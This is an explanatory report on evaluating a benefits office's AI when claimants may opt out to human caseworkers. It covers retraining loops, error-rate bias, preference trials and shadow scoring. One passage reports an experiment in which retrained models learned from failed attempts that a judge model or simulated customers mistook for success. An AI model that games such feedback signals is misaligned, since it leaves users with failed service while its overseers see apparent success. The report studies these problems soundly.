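If an operator retrains its AI only on recent cases from the AI track, the people who opted out will be missing from the training data as well as the error rate.

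Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people leave a service that works badly for them. Developers usually train a model to make its average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, as small as possible, so a small group has little influence on the result. In each round of their model, the number of users in each group is:

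users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of a group that stays falls as the group's average loss rises. The operator then trains a new model on whoever is there, and the next round begins.

In one of their examples, two groups of equal size want different answers, −1 and +1, but the model must give everyone the same number. A user's loss is the square of the distance between that number and the one they want. The model starts out fair, with an answer of 0 that gives both groups the same loss. If the +1 group then grows by chance to 55% of users, the answer with the lowest average loss moves to 0.1. Under the example's rule for who leaves, about 44% of the larger group then stay, compared with 30% of the smaller one. The larger group's share rises again, and the answer moves further towards +1, until the model serves only that group.

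Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that was about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Random fluctuations were enough to start the drift, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data. Training the model to do well on the least favourable mix of users, instead of the actual mix, could prevent this without knowing anyone's group. But the researchers consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the ones who have historically faced discrimination.

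The drift can occur under quite general conditions. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) considers models that serve one group better and the other worse as the first group's share of users grows. It proves that once the shares begin to shift, they keep shifting in the same direction. Retention rates needn't differ much. If two groups gain equal numbers of new users each round, but 90% of one group and 80% of the other stay from round to round, the first group eventually becomes twice as large.

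Some common fairness rules don't stop a group from shrinking as people leave. Zhang and colleagues tested a single cut-off score for everyone, equal approval rates, and equal rates of wrongful approval. A model can satisfy any of these rules and still make more errors for one group, which will then shrink if errors drive people away. Requiring equal error rates does keep the groups in proportion, but only if people leave because of errors. If they leave for another reason, the operator would have to equalise whatever drives them away instead.

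Both papers are about people who leave a service altogether and take their data with them. A claimant who opts out of the AI still gets a decision from a caseworker, and the office has both the file and the decision. It could train the AI on those cases too, although 10% of the decisions would be wrong. The loop can start only if the office leaves those cases out of the training data, perhaps because the two tracks use separate computer systems.

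Even then, the AI doesn't necessarily get worse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that changing how often each kind of person appears in the data doesn't change the best prediction for any of them, as long as every kind is still present and the model is flexible enough to treat each kind separately. The models in the 2018 examples can't do this because they must apply one number or one straight dividing line to both groups, but many current models are far more flexible.

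But Hardt's result assumes a model with unlimited data. The office's AI would get 200 unusual records a month instead of 1,000, so it would need five months to get as many as it once got in one. The result also assumes that people with the same information on file are alike whether they stay or leave. If claimants leave because of something that isn't in the file, further training on those who stay won't teach the AI about it.

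Suppose the shortage of examples raises the AI's error rate on unusual records from 35% to 45%, and that 900 of the 1,000 people with such records now opt out, up from 800. The full-population error rate rises from 8% to 9%, but the AI-track rate falls from 5.7% to 5.5%. The office's total errors also fall, from 620 to 605, because more people go to caseworkers. Every figure the office sees therefore improves even though the AI has become less accurate. The change immediately harms the 100 people with unusual records who stay on the AI track. It would also harm the other 900 if the office ran out of caseworkers or closed the human track.

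Leavers can also distort a comparison between two versions of an AI. Suppose a new version errs on 50% of unusual records and 4% of all others. On the stayers' claims it makes 444 errors, compared with 500 for the old version, so it looks better in a test on the AI track. On all 10,000 claims, however, it would make 860 errors, compared with 800 for the old version. The new version is therefore a good choice only if the office plans to keep caseworkers for the leavers.

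Tests on existing users can mislead even when they include all of those users. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, simulated a change that made recommendations 75% better for one kind of user and about 6% worse for another. The number of users rose and stayed above its old level until the seventh period, so the change would have looked successful in a short trial, but the number eventually settled below that level. The second kind of user was more numerous, and the small decline in quality took longer to drive them away.

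### Evidence from real systems

Most of the evidence for the retraining loop comes from simulations. In their closest approach to a real test, Hashimoto and colleagues had online workers use an autocomplete system to copy out tweets, some in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The researchers asked 1,000 users for feedback, including whether they would keep using the system, and then simulated the departures because a live version would have been too expensive. With the researchers' training method, the share willing to continue with the African-American English tweets rose from about 70% to 85%. The workers were assigned their tweets, so these weren't necessarily in their own dialect.

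Zhang and colleagues used artificial data and a standard dataset on people's incomes, and assumed a rule for who would leave. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) also relied on a simulator in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, and say that testing on real users is often costly or impossible.

More recent work supports the first half of the loop, in which people leave because the system serves them badly. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly played less popular music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Poor recommendations are a plausible reason, but people with unusual tastes may also be more likely to use several services or lose interest. For the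 second half of the loop, the researchers again used a simulation, fitted to the platform's data, in which the system came to favour the popular-music listeners and lose the others.

Another recent experiment retrained real language models, but with simulated users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do shopping tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one version, a second model judged success from the user's reaction and often mistook politely giving up for approval. Three of the five runs of that version collapsed. In a separate customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. A benefits office that treated every uncontested decision as correct could also mistake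 giving up for approval.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Arithmetic alone shows that people who opt out can distort an error rate. Some observational evidence supports the claim that badly served people leave more often. The claim that retraining then makes the AI worse for them rests mainly on theory and simulation. Nobody seems to have tested this last claim in a two-track system, or to have published both the AI-track and the full-population error rate for one.

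### Fewer complaints about the AI

An office also learns about errors from complaints, and opt-outs can reduce complaints by more than they reduce errors. Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he asked why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, his answer was that the businesses most likely to complain had quickly switched to trucks. The managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the state subsidised the railways. Hirschman thought state schools could suffer in the same way if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

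Suppose half of the errors made by the benefits office's AI are wrongful refusals. Suppose also that the kind of people who opt out complain about 60% of the wrongful refusals they receive, and everyone else complains about 20%.

| | AI errors | Complaints about wrongful refusals by the AI | Of these, from people with unusual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | 800 | 140 | 91 |
| Original opt-outs | 500 | 50 | 7 |

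With the opt-out, errors fall by 38% and complaints by 64%. Without it, nearly two-thirds of complaints come from people with unusual records, and anyone who read them would notice the pattern. With it, people with unusual records make seven complaints a month, even though the AI is still wrong about 35% of the unusual records it decides. Others with unusual records who would have complained have opted out, so their complaints no longer draw attention to the errors affecting the 200 who stayed.

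Some evidence suggests that complaints depend on whether people can go elsewhere. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo studied complaints about local telephone service as competition increased, and report considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors. They tested it on tweets to large US airlines and found that the number of tweets rose when quality fell. Both studies are about why people complain, and neither shows that an organisation gets worse once its most vocal customers have left, which is the part of Hirschman's argument that matters most here.

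### When leaving is a warning

The argument so far assumes that the office looks only at errors and complaints, but the office also knows who opted out. In the original example, 40% of group B leave the AI track, compared with 5% of group A. If the office sorts claims by type of record, 80% of people with unusual records leave, compared with about 4% of everyone else. These numbers would give the office good reason to investigate, possibly sooner than if it had waited for complaints. Without an opt-out, these people could not have signaled their distrust before the AI decided.

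Opt-outs are also harder to ignore than the railways' lost customers were. The railways had no more work to do for a business that switched to trucks, but at the benefits office a caseworker has to spend time on everyone who opts out. That gives the office a reason to find out why people are leaving. But it could also reduce the caseworkers' workload by making the opt-out harder to find, which would keep more people on the AI track without improving the AI.

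Hirschman accepted that people leaving can prompt an organisation to improve. But he thought that when the most committed parents left a school, losing their complaints would probably do more harm than their departure did good. Two-track systems may fare better, because people who opt out still deal with the same office and can tell it what was wrong with the AI, though they have less reason to complain once a caseworker has settled their claim.

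A high opt-out rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is performing badly. In a survey experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers wanted an opt-out about as much when the AI was accurate as when it wasn't. If all 1,200 people who opt out come from group A, the opt-out rate is 15% in group A and zero in group B, even though the AI's error rate is four times as high for group B. An office that used opt-out rates to decide where to improve the AI would start with the wrong group.

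## How can the AI be tested when people choose who decides?

The simplest test, comparing the two tracks' error rates, can mislead because each track decides different people's claims. At the benefits office, the AI's 5.7% error rate looks better than the caseworkers' 10%, but the AI would have got 25% of the opted-out people's claims wrong.

| Who decides | Error rate on stayers' claims | Error rate on leavers' claims | Error rate on all claims |
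|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.7% | 25% | 8% |
| Caseworkers | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A fair comparison would look at the AI's rate and the caseworkers' rate for the same group, either stayers or leavers. The office can't make one, because it knows only the AI's rate for stayers and the caseworkers' rate for leavers.

The caseworkers in the example are equally accurate with everyone. If they also found unusual records harder, comparing the two tracks would be even more misleading. Suppose they err on 20% of claims with unusual records and 8% of all others. Their error rate on claims from people who opted out would then be 16%, nearly three times the AI's 5.7% on the claims it decided, even though the AI would have made more errors than the caseworkers on the claims they handled.

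### When nobody learns the right answer

Real offices also often never find out whether a decision was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" is the correct answer for a case, and labels are selective when the decision determines whether anyone learns that answer. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

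*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

The share of errors that goes unrecorded can differ between tracks. Suppose later checks at the benefits office catch every wrong payment, but only a fifth of wrongly refused claimants complain. If 80% of the AI's errors are wrongful refusals and 80% of the caseworkers' errors are wrong payments, the office counts 180 of the AI's 500 errors and about 101 of the caseworkers' 120. The recorded error rates are then 2.0% for the AI and 8.4% for the caseworkers, which exaggerates the AI's advantage.

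Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges see similar mixes of defendants, and one releases 90 out of 100 while the other releases 80. An evaluator uses the AI to rank the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and sets aside the 10 riskiest. The remaining 80 were all released, so the evaluator knows how many failed to return to court and can compare that number with the number among the 80 the stricter judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation between decision-makers to train a model as well as test one.

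Contraction depends on cases reaching the decision-makers more or less at random. Ten caseworkers who take claims from the same pile may meet that condition, but the AI and the caseworkers don't, because claimants chose between them.

The office could deal with missing answers by having specialists re-examine a random sample of claims from both tracks, including refusals. The methods below assume the office does this and address the other gap, which is that the AI never decided the claims of people who opted out.

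### Assuming the best and the worst

The office can still work out a range for the AI's error rate without assuming anything about the leavers. The AI made 500 errors on the stayers' claims, and it would have made between 0 and 1,200 on the leavers' 1,200 claims. Its error rate on all 10,000 claims is therefore between 5% (500 errors) and 17% (1,700 errors).

| | AI's errors on stayers' claims | Leavers | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | True rate |
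|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 380 | 400 | 4.75% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Group B | 120 | 800 | 6% | 46% | 20% |
| Everyone | 500 | 1,200 | 5% | 17% | 8% |

The width of each range equals the share of people who opted out. If 2% of claimants had opted out, the range would be two percentage points wide, and the office might need nothing more. With 12% opting out, the office can't tell whether the AI is more accurate than its caseworkers. It also can't be sure that the AI serves group B worse than group A, because the two groups' ranges overlap.

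Modest assumptions can narrow the range a lot. Suppose the office assumes that the AI's error rate on leavers' claims would be at least as high as on stayers' claims, but no higher than the 35% it has for stayers with unusual records. The range shrinks to between 5.7% and 9.2%, entirely below the caseworkers' 10%. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which assumption to dispute.

Worst-case ranges have been useful in practice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, but the researchers wanted to know how well it would have done.

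The researchers knew what the algorithm would have recommended in every case. The uncertain cases were those in which the judge demanded cash bail and the algorithm would not have. They made up 9.4% of the cases the judge decided without seeing the algorithm's recommendation. As D'Amour explains, such cases determine the width of the range of possible differences between the two error rates. Each could be a mistake by the judge or by the algorithm, so the range spans twice 9.4%, or nearly 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial and using details of each case.

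The range was then narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash from more people who didn't need that incentive. A test can therefore show that a system performs worse than a person even if the system never decides a case. The results use interim data and concern a simple scoring formula based on age and criminal history, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of current AI.

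The benefits office has a harder time testing its AI than the researchers in Wisconsin did, because the office doesn't know what the AI would have decided on the claims of people who opted out.

### Making the stayers resemble everyone

An office that knows more about its claimants can try reweighting, which means counting some stayers more than once so that the weighted group has the same make-up as all 10,000 claimants. Suppose the office can tell which records are unusual. Only 200 of the 1,000 people with such records stayed, so each of them counts five times. The AI's 35% error rate on their claims then represents 350 errors for the 1,000, and its 5% rate on everyone else's represents 450 errors for the other 9,000. The total is 800 errors for 10,000 claimants, which gives the true rate of 8%.

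If the office records only which group people belong to, reweighting barely helps, because within group B the people who left differ from those who stayed in a way the office hasn't recorded. The AI is wrong about 5% of group A's stayers and 10% of group B's, which gives an estimate of 600 errors, or 6%.

Recording the type of record may not be enough either. Suppose the people with the most confusing histories are the most likely to leave. The AI might then err on 40% of the 800 unusual records whose owners left, but only 15% of the 200 whose owners stayed. Its error rate for all 1,000 would still be 35%. Reweighting again gives 6%, and the stayers' results would not reveal the mistake.

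*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact answer. First, among people with the same recorded traits, whether the outcome is known must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of appearing in the data. The second condition fails if all 1,000 people with unusual records leave, because no similar people remain who could be counted more than once to stand in for them. When the first condition fails, the paper offers a range instead.

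### How refusals change school test results

School testing in the United States shows that refusals can distort published figures. Many parents keep their children out of annual state tests. *About 20 percent of NY students refused to take spring tests* (2015) reports that about 200,000 pupils in New York refused the tests in spring 2015 and 900,000 took them, and that the state's education chief acknowledged that the refusals had affected the results. Chalkbeat's *NYC's test opt-out rate doubled in the wake of the pandemic* (2024) reports that the state's refusal rate was nearly 19% in 2019 and just below 14% in 2023. In roughly a quarter of Long Island's districts, it was above 50%.

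The pupils who refuse state tests aren't typical. Cremata (2019), in *How Would Test Opt-out Impact Accountability Measures?*, cites a poll of Californian parents in which 3% of those with household incomes below $35,000 said they had let their children skip state tests, compared with 21% of those with incomes above $150,000. Education Next's *Who Opts Out of State Tests?* also found more refusals in New York's richer districts, but among similarly wealthy districts, refusals were more common where scores were lower. The New York figures are district averages, and the state doesn't publish data showing which pupils within a district refused.

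Cremata used the records of 315,355 Californian pupils to simulate growing refusals, assuming that the same kinds of pupils kept refusing. As the refusal rate rose from zero to 20%, the share of tested pupils who were proficient in maths fell from 48% to 43%, although no pupil had learned less. The implied proficiency rate among the missing pupils is (48% − 0.8 × 43%) / 0.2, or 68%. Losing these stronger pupils makes the schools look worse than they are. The bias is in the opposite direction at the benefits office, where the AI looks better than it is because harder cases leave.

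Cremata also looked at a growth measure, which estimates how much a school improves its pupils' scores after adjusting for their earlier results, poverty, disability and similar traits. The measure hardly changed as refusals rose. This seems to be good evidence for adjusting, but the simulated refusals were based on recorded traits, many of which the measure already adjusts for. The simulation therefore couldn't test what happens when families refuse for unrecorded reasons.

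Federal law is blunter and counts test refusals beyond the first 5% of pupils as failures. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education § 6311*, states must test at least 95% of all pupils and 95% of each subgroup, such as pupils with disabilities or from poor families. To calculate the proficiency rate, a state divides the number of proficient pupils by the number tested or by 95% of all pupils, whichever is greater. If 80 of a school's 100 pupils take the test and 40 are proficient, the school's rate is 40/95, or 42%, instead of 50%. This is close to the worst case of 40%, which assumes that none of the untested pupils are proficient.

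At the benefits office, this rule would divide the AI's 8,300 correct decisions by 9,500, giving an error rate of 12.6%. This is further from the true 8% than the 5.7% on the AI track, but it is cautious because it overestimates the error rate. The requirement for each subgroup would be more useful. Exactly 95% of group A stay on the AI track, but only 60% of group B do, so the AI's results for group B would fail the coverage test and an auditor would know not to rely on them.

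A rule like this also changes incentives. Education Next suggests that some administrators may have encouraged refusals to hide poor results. Counting missing pupils as failures removes that incentive but gives schools a reason to discourage refusals. A campaigner told Chalkbeat that parents in New York City still reported unwelcome pressure to have their children take the tests. If regulators counted opt-outs as AI errors, operators would have a similar reason to make opting out difficult. Regulators could avoid this by requiring operators to publish the share of each group's cases that the AI decides, without penalising them for that share.

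### Nudging a random half

The office can learn something about the AI by influencing the choices of some people, picked at random. Suppose everyone gets the usual letter, and a random half also get a text message reminding them that they can ask for a caseworker. Of the 5,000 people in each half, 600 opt out without the text and 800 opt out with it. The halves should otherwise be alike, so the text persuaded 200 more people to opt out.

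The AI makes 250 errors in the half without the text and 225 in the half with it. Handing over those 200 claims therefore removes 25 errors, so the AI would have got 12.5% of those claims wrong.

This is the AI's error rate for people who were already close to opting out. It doesn't measure the 25% rate for people who leave without a reminder, or the 5.4% rate for those who stay despite one. Economists call this a local effect because it applies only to people whose choice the reminder changed.

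The calculation assumes that the text affects errors only by changing who decides. If the text also prompted people to send in missing documents, the AI would make fewer errors on the claims it still decided, and the office would wrongly attribute the difference to the 200 who left. The calculation also assumes that the text didn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have asked for a caseworker.

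The estimate is imprecise too. In one month, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25 errors between the halves. After a year of similar months, the estimate of 12.5% would still have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

To learn about the people who originally opted out of the AI track, the office would have to persuade some of them to stay, perhaps by advertising how quickly the AI decides. Those it persuaded would probably be the least determined to leave. The office would also be steering people towards a track that may well misjudge them, which is hard to justify just to collect a statistic.

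### Trials that let some people choose

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients have strong feelings about their treatment. One solution is a two-stage trial, which *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) traces to a 1989 paper by Gerta Rücker. Researchers first assign patients at random to either a choice arm, where they pick their treatment, or a random arm, where they get one by lot.

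The random arm contains people who would have picked each treatment, in the same proportions as the choice arm. This makes it possible to work out how people would have done with the treatment they didn't want. For the benefits office, the calculation is:

AI's rate in the random arm = share who stay × AI's rate for stayers + share who leave × AI's rate for leavers

The random arm shows that the AI errs on 8% of claims when it decides for everyone. In the choice arm, 88% of people stay with the AI, which errs on 5.7% of their claims. Its error rate for leavers must then be (8% − 0.88 × 5.7%) / 0.12, or about 25%. A similar calculation gives the caseworkers' error rate for stayers, so the office can complete the table that it couldn't fill in by comparing the tracks.

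Walter and colleagues use these figures to define three effects:

- The treatment effect is the difference between the AI and the caseworkers when each decides for everyone. Here it is 8% − 10%, or −2 points.
- The selection effect is the difference between stayers and leavers, averaged over both tracks. Here it is 7.8% − 17.5%, or −9.7 points.
- The preference effect is half the difference between what the AI does for stayers, whose error rate it lowers by 4.3 points, and for leavers, whose error rate it raises by 15. Here it is also −9.7 points.

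The selection and preference effects are equal only because the caseworkers are equally accurate with everyone. An ordinary trial would measure only the treatment effect. An office that acted on that result would give everyone the AI, which would be a mistake because of the preference effect.

The Philippine hiring experiment has this structure, with two assigned groups and one that could choose. On the language test, applicants assigned to the AI averaged 3.18, and the 78% who preferred it averaged 3.14 after choosing it. Applicants who preferred a human would therefore have averaged (3.18 − 0.78 × 3.14) / 0.22, or about 3.32, after an AI interview. The same calculation for human interviews fills in the rest:

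| | Average after an AI interview | Average after a human interview |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who prefer the AI | 3.14 | 3.24 |
| Applicants who prefer a human | 3.32 | 3.37 |

The two kinds of applicant differ by 0.13 to 0.18 points after the same kind of interview, while the interviewer makes a difference of 0.05 to 0.10 points. These numbers are rough, because a change of 0.01 in the average for applicants assigned to the AI would move the 3.32 by nearly 0.05, and because the 78% is based on everyone who chose, though only about a quarter of them took the test.

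Jabarian and Henkel's data also has selective labels, because the firm learned whether applicants stayed in the job only if it had hired them.

### What preference trials need

These trials have to be large. Walter and colleagues reanalysed one that compared surgery with drug treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding, using results from 227 women. Surgery was better by 12.1 points on a bleeding score, with a 95% margin of error of about three points. The selection effect was 3.0 points with a margin of about 13, so it could have been large in either direction or absent. One reason for the wide margin was that 90 of the 130 women in the choice arm had no preference, so only 40 chose.

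The benefits office would have the same problem because so few people leave. If it assigned 1,000 claims to the AI at random, it could estimate the AI's overall error rate to within about 1.7 points. Estimating the rate for the 12% who leave means dividing by 0.12, which makes the uncertainty about eight times larger, so the office could only place that rate between roughly 10% and 40%.

People may also refuse to take part or withdraw later. In the bleeding trial, 41 women in the random arm withdrew after entering, compared with 5 in the choice arm. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* points out that patients with strong preferences may decline to be randomised, which makes the results less applicable to everyone else. At the benefits office, such people would mostly be leavers. If half of the leavers refused to enter the random arm, the AI's error rate there would be 6.9% instead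 of 8%. The calculation would then put its error rate for leavers at 16%, below the true 25%.

The wording of the choice can also affect who opts out. The bleeding trial invited women to say so if they felt "strongly" about a treatment, which may have deterred those with milder preferences. The benefits office should word the choice in its trial exactly as it does in its ordinary letter. Otherwise, different kinds of people will opt out in the trial than in practice.

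Assigning people to the AI against their wishes would also harm some of them. Among 1,000 people assigned to the AI, about 120 would have opted out. The AI would get 30 of their claims wrong, compared with 12 for caseworkers. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* describes a gentler design, which gives people with a preference what they want and randomises only the rest. No unwilling person would face the AI, but the office would learn nothing about how the AI treats people who opt out.

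### Shadow scoring

In shadow scoring, the office runs the AI on the files of people who opted out, but a caseworker decides each claim without seeing the AI's output. The office later checks that output against the right answer. Doing this for all 1,200 people who opted out would give the AI's error rate on their claims, which the office could combine with the rate on everyone else's claims to get the rate for the full population.

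This is possible because, as D'Amour emphasises, an office can run an AI on a case that a person has already decided, but it can't rerun a person's judgment under different conditions. So it is much easier to learn how the AI would have treated leavers than how caseworkers would have treated stayers.

The office could score a random sample of 200 leavers' files instead of scoring everyone. This would put the AI's error rate for leavers at 25%, give or take six points. That estimate is more precise than the one from the trial with 1,000 claims, and getting it wouldn't cause any wrong decisions.

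Testing the AI requires the right answers, and the caseworkers' decisions are a poor substitute. If caseworkers err on 10% of these claims and the AI on 25%, they will disagree on 15% of claims if the AI repeats all the caseworkers' mistakes, and on 35% if the two never make the same mistake. An office that counted every disagreement as an AI error could therefore underestimate or overestimate the AI's error rate by as much as 10 points.

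The test also has to use the file the AI would have received. If a caseworker phones the claimant and adds a letter from a foreign employer, the AI will do better with the fuller file than it would have with the original. The office can avoid this by saving a copy of the file when the person opts out. This doesn't work for interviews, because an AI interviewer asks its own follow-up questions, and a recording of a recruiter's conversation can't show how the applicant would have answered them.

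### Does shadow scoring ignore the refusal?

Whether shadow scoring respects an opt-out depends on what the person was refusing. It does if they only didn't want a machine to decide their claim, but not if they didn't want the AI to process their medical history, even if nobody uses the result. It also overrides the wishes of people who object to AI in principle, since it uses their files to help improve a system they wanted no part in. For private companies, California's rules appear to protect these objectors by banning the processing itself.

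The best argument for scoring leavers without asking them is that other people depend on the result. At the benefits office, the 200 claimants with unusual records who stayed with the AI face a 35% error rate, and the leavers' files contain most of the evidence that could persuade the office to fix it. Public bodies already check samples of their decisions without asking each person's permission, and an accuracy test could count as another such check.

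However, unlike an ordinary audit, running the AI on the claims of people who opted out does what they asked the office not to do. If the office told them "the AI will not look at your claim", it has broken a promise. If that became known, some people would stop trusting the human track, and a few might not claim at all. The office could promise only that the AI won't decide the claim, which would be honest but would offer less to people who care about privacy.

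### Asking leavers for permission

As a compromise, the office could write to people who opted out, after a caseworker has decided their claim, and ask whether it may run the AI on their file as a test. The letter would make clear that their answer can't affect the claim. This respects their refusal, but the test would include only those who agree, so people would be selecting themselves a second time.

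Suppose 600 of the 1,200 leavers agree: 300 from group A and 300 with unusual records. The AI errs on 120 of their claims, or 20%. This is below the 25% for all leavers because people with unusual records were less willing to agree. If the office applied the 20% rate to every leaver, it would estimate the full-population rate at 7.4%, which is much closer to the true 8% than the 5.7% on the AI track. The worst-case range would also be half as wide, running from 6.2% to 12.2% instead of from 5% to 17%. If the office knows which records are unusual, it can reweight the volunteers and recover the full 8%, as long as the volunteers with unusual records resemble the other leavers with such records.

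Research on health records suggests that volunteers may not be typical. In 2004 Jack Tu and colleagues described a Canadian stroke registry that needed patients' written consent. It enrolled 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. Among enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. A study of the enrolled patients alone would have made stroke look far less deadly than it was. Many of the others had died or gone home before anyone could ask for their consent. Likewise, leavers who never answer the benefits office's letter may be ill or have moved, so they shouldn't be counted as having refused.

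In 2009 Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that asked a total of 161,604 patients for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds agreed. They differed from the rest in characteristics such as age, income and health, but neither the direction nor the size of the differences was consistent from study to study. The benefits office therefore couldn't use another institution's results to correct for these differences. It would have to compare its own volunteers with its other leavers, using whatever it had recorded about both.

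Two other tests don't use leavers' files. The office could run the AI on claims that caseworkers decided before the AI was introduced, which would include claims from people who would have opted out. It would need to exclude any claims used to train the AI, and the results would become less relevant as claimants and rules changed. The office could also invent claims with foreign employers, changes of name and strings of short jobs. It would know the right answers from the start, but the test would cover only the difficulties its writers had thought of.

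## What should be recorded once the system is running?

A test measures how well an AI performs at one time. Afterwards the office may update the model, the rules may change, and different people may start to opt out. From month to month, a manager is most likely to watch the AI-track error rate. If that rate falls, the AI may have improved, or the group of people whose claims it decides may have changed.

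### A better model or different people

In the original example, the benefits office's AI-track error rate falls from 8% to 5.7% when 1,200 people opt out and the model stays the same. The rate would fall by the same amount if nobody opted out and a new version of the AI erred on 12% of unusual records instead of 35%.

| | Before | Better model, nobody leaves | Same model, 1,200 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
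| Claims the AI decides | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,800 |
| Share with unusual records | 10% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Error rate on unusual records | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| Error rate on other records | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI-track error rate | 8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The office can tell the two cases apart by reweighting this month's results to match the old mix of claims. The rate then stays at 5.7% if the model has improved, and returns to 8% if the model is the same.

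Like any reweighting, this works only if the office records the characteristic that matters. If it recorded only people's groups, it would calculate 6% and attribute 2 of the 2.3 points to an improvement in the model, even though the model hasn't changed.

A log of software updates is an easy extra check on whether the model has improved, because it can't have improved if it hasn't changed. But operators don't always control the updates. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, workshop participants described difficulty keeping up with suppliers' rapid releases. The office could also test each version on the same few hundred old claims with known answers. Opt-outs can't affect the score on this test, though the old claims will gradually become less typical of new ones.

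Another advantage of counting who is on each track is that it doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. Rao and colleagues cite research that says correct answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The office can count the unusual records on the AI track as claims arrive, perhaps months before it learns how many it got wrong.

### The opt-out rate as a warning

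In the original example, 40% of group B opt out, compared with 5% of group A. On an average working day, that means about 38 of 95 people in group B and 19 of 380 in group A. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the office would have reason to investigate by the end of the first day. The difference in the AI's error rates would take longer to find. Among people who don't opt out, the AI errs on 10% of group B's claims and 5% of group A's, and the office would have to check more than 400 claims from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

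An opt-out rate can be too low to reveal a problem if few people know they can opt out. If only a quarter of each group knows, the rates fall to 10% for group B and 1.25% for group A. Comparing the groups is still useful, because group B opts out at eight times group A's rate. It stops being useful if the letter is much less clear to one group than to the other. If everyone in group A understands the letter but only one in eight people in group B does, both groups opt out at 5%. The comparison then shows no difference, even though the AI is still wrong about 35% of unusual records.

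Delay also lowers the rate, so a manager could easily take the effect of a longer queue for growing trust in the AI.

The opt-out rate can also rise when the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. In the airport survey, about five times as many respondents were concerned about privacy as about the software's accuracy. If news of a data leak made another 600 people in group A opt out, the group's rate would rise from 5% to 12.5%, even though the AI would have served nearly all of those 600 people well. A campaign could have the same effect. But if the campaign told people about an option they had missed, the higher rate would be more informative than the earlier one.

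Customer feedback has similar problems. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

A high or rising opt-out rate is therefore a reason to check a sample of decisions, but a low rate doesn't justify stopping the checks. Changes in the rate are usually easier to interpret than its level, provided the office also records when it reworded the letter, when the queue grew and when the AI was in the news.

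### Closing the human track

The most harmful mistake a manager could make with these figures is to close the human track because the AI's 5.7% looks better than the caseworkers' 10%. The two groups would fare very differently:

| | Errors with the human track | Errors after closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 420 (5.25%) | 400 (5%) |
| Group B | 200 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 620 (6.2%) | 800 (8%) |

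The extra errors all fall on the 800 people with unusual records who had opted out. The AI gets 280 of their claims wrong, compared with 80 when caseworkers decided them. For the 400 people in group A who had opted out, the AI is slightly more accurate than caseworkers were.

The AI-track error rate then jumps from 5.7% to 8% in a month because the hardest cases have returned to the same AI. The manager may misread the figures again and conclude that the AI has got worse. And since nobody can opt out any more, the office has lost the figure that would have pointed to group B.

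An office could reasonably argue for closing the track because of the staff time it takes. If unusual records take caseworkers three times as long as ordinary ones, as in the earlier example, the 1,200 claims take about 2,330 hours a month. That work prevents 180 errors, or one for about every 13 hours. The office might decide that those hours would do more good on appeals. But it should make that argument openly, and not claim that the AI is more accurate for the people who would lose their caseworker.

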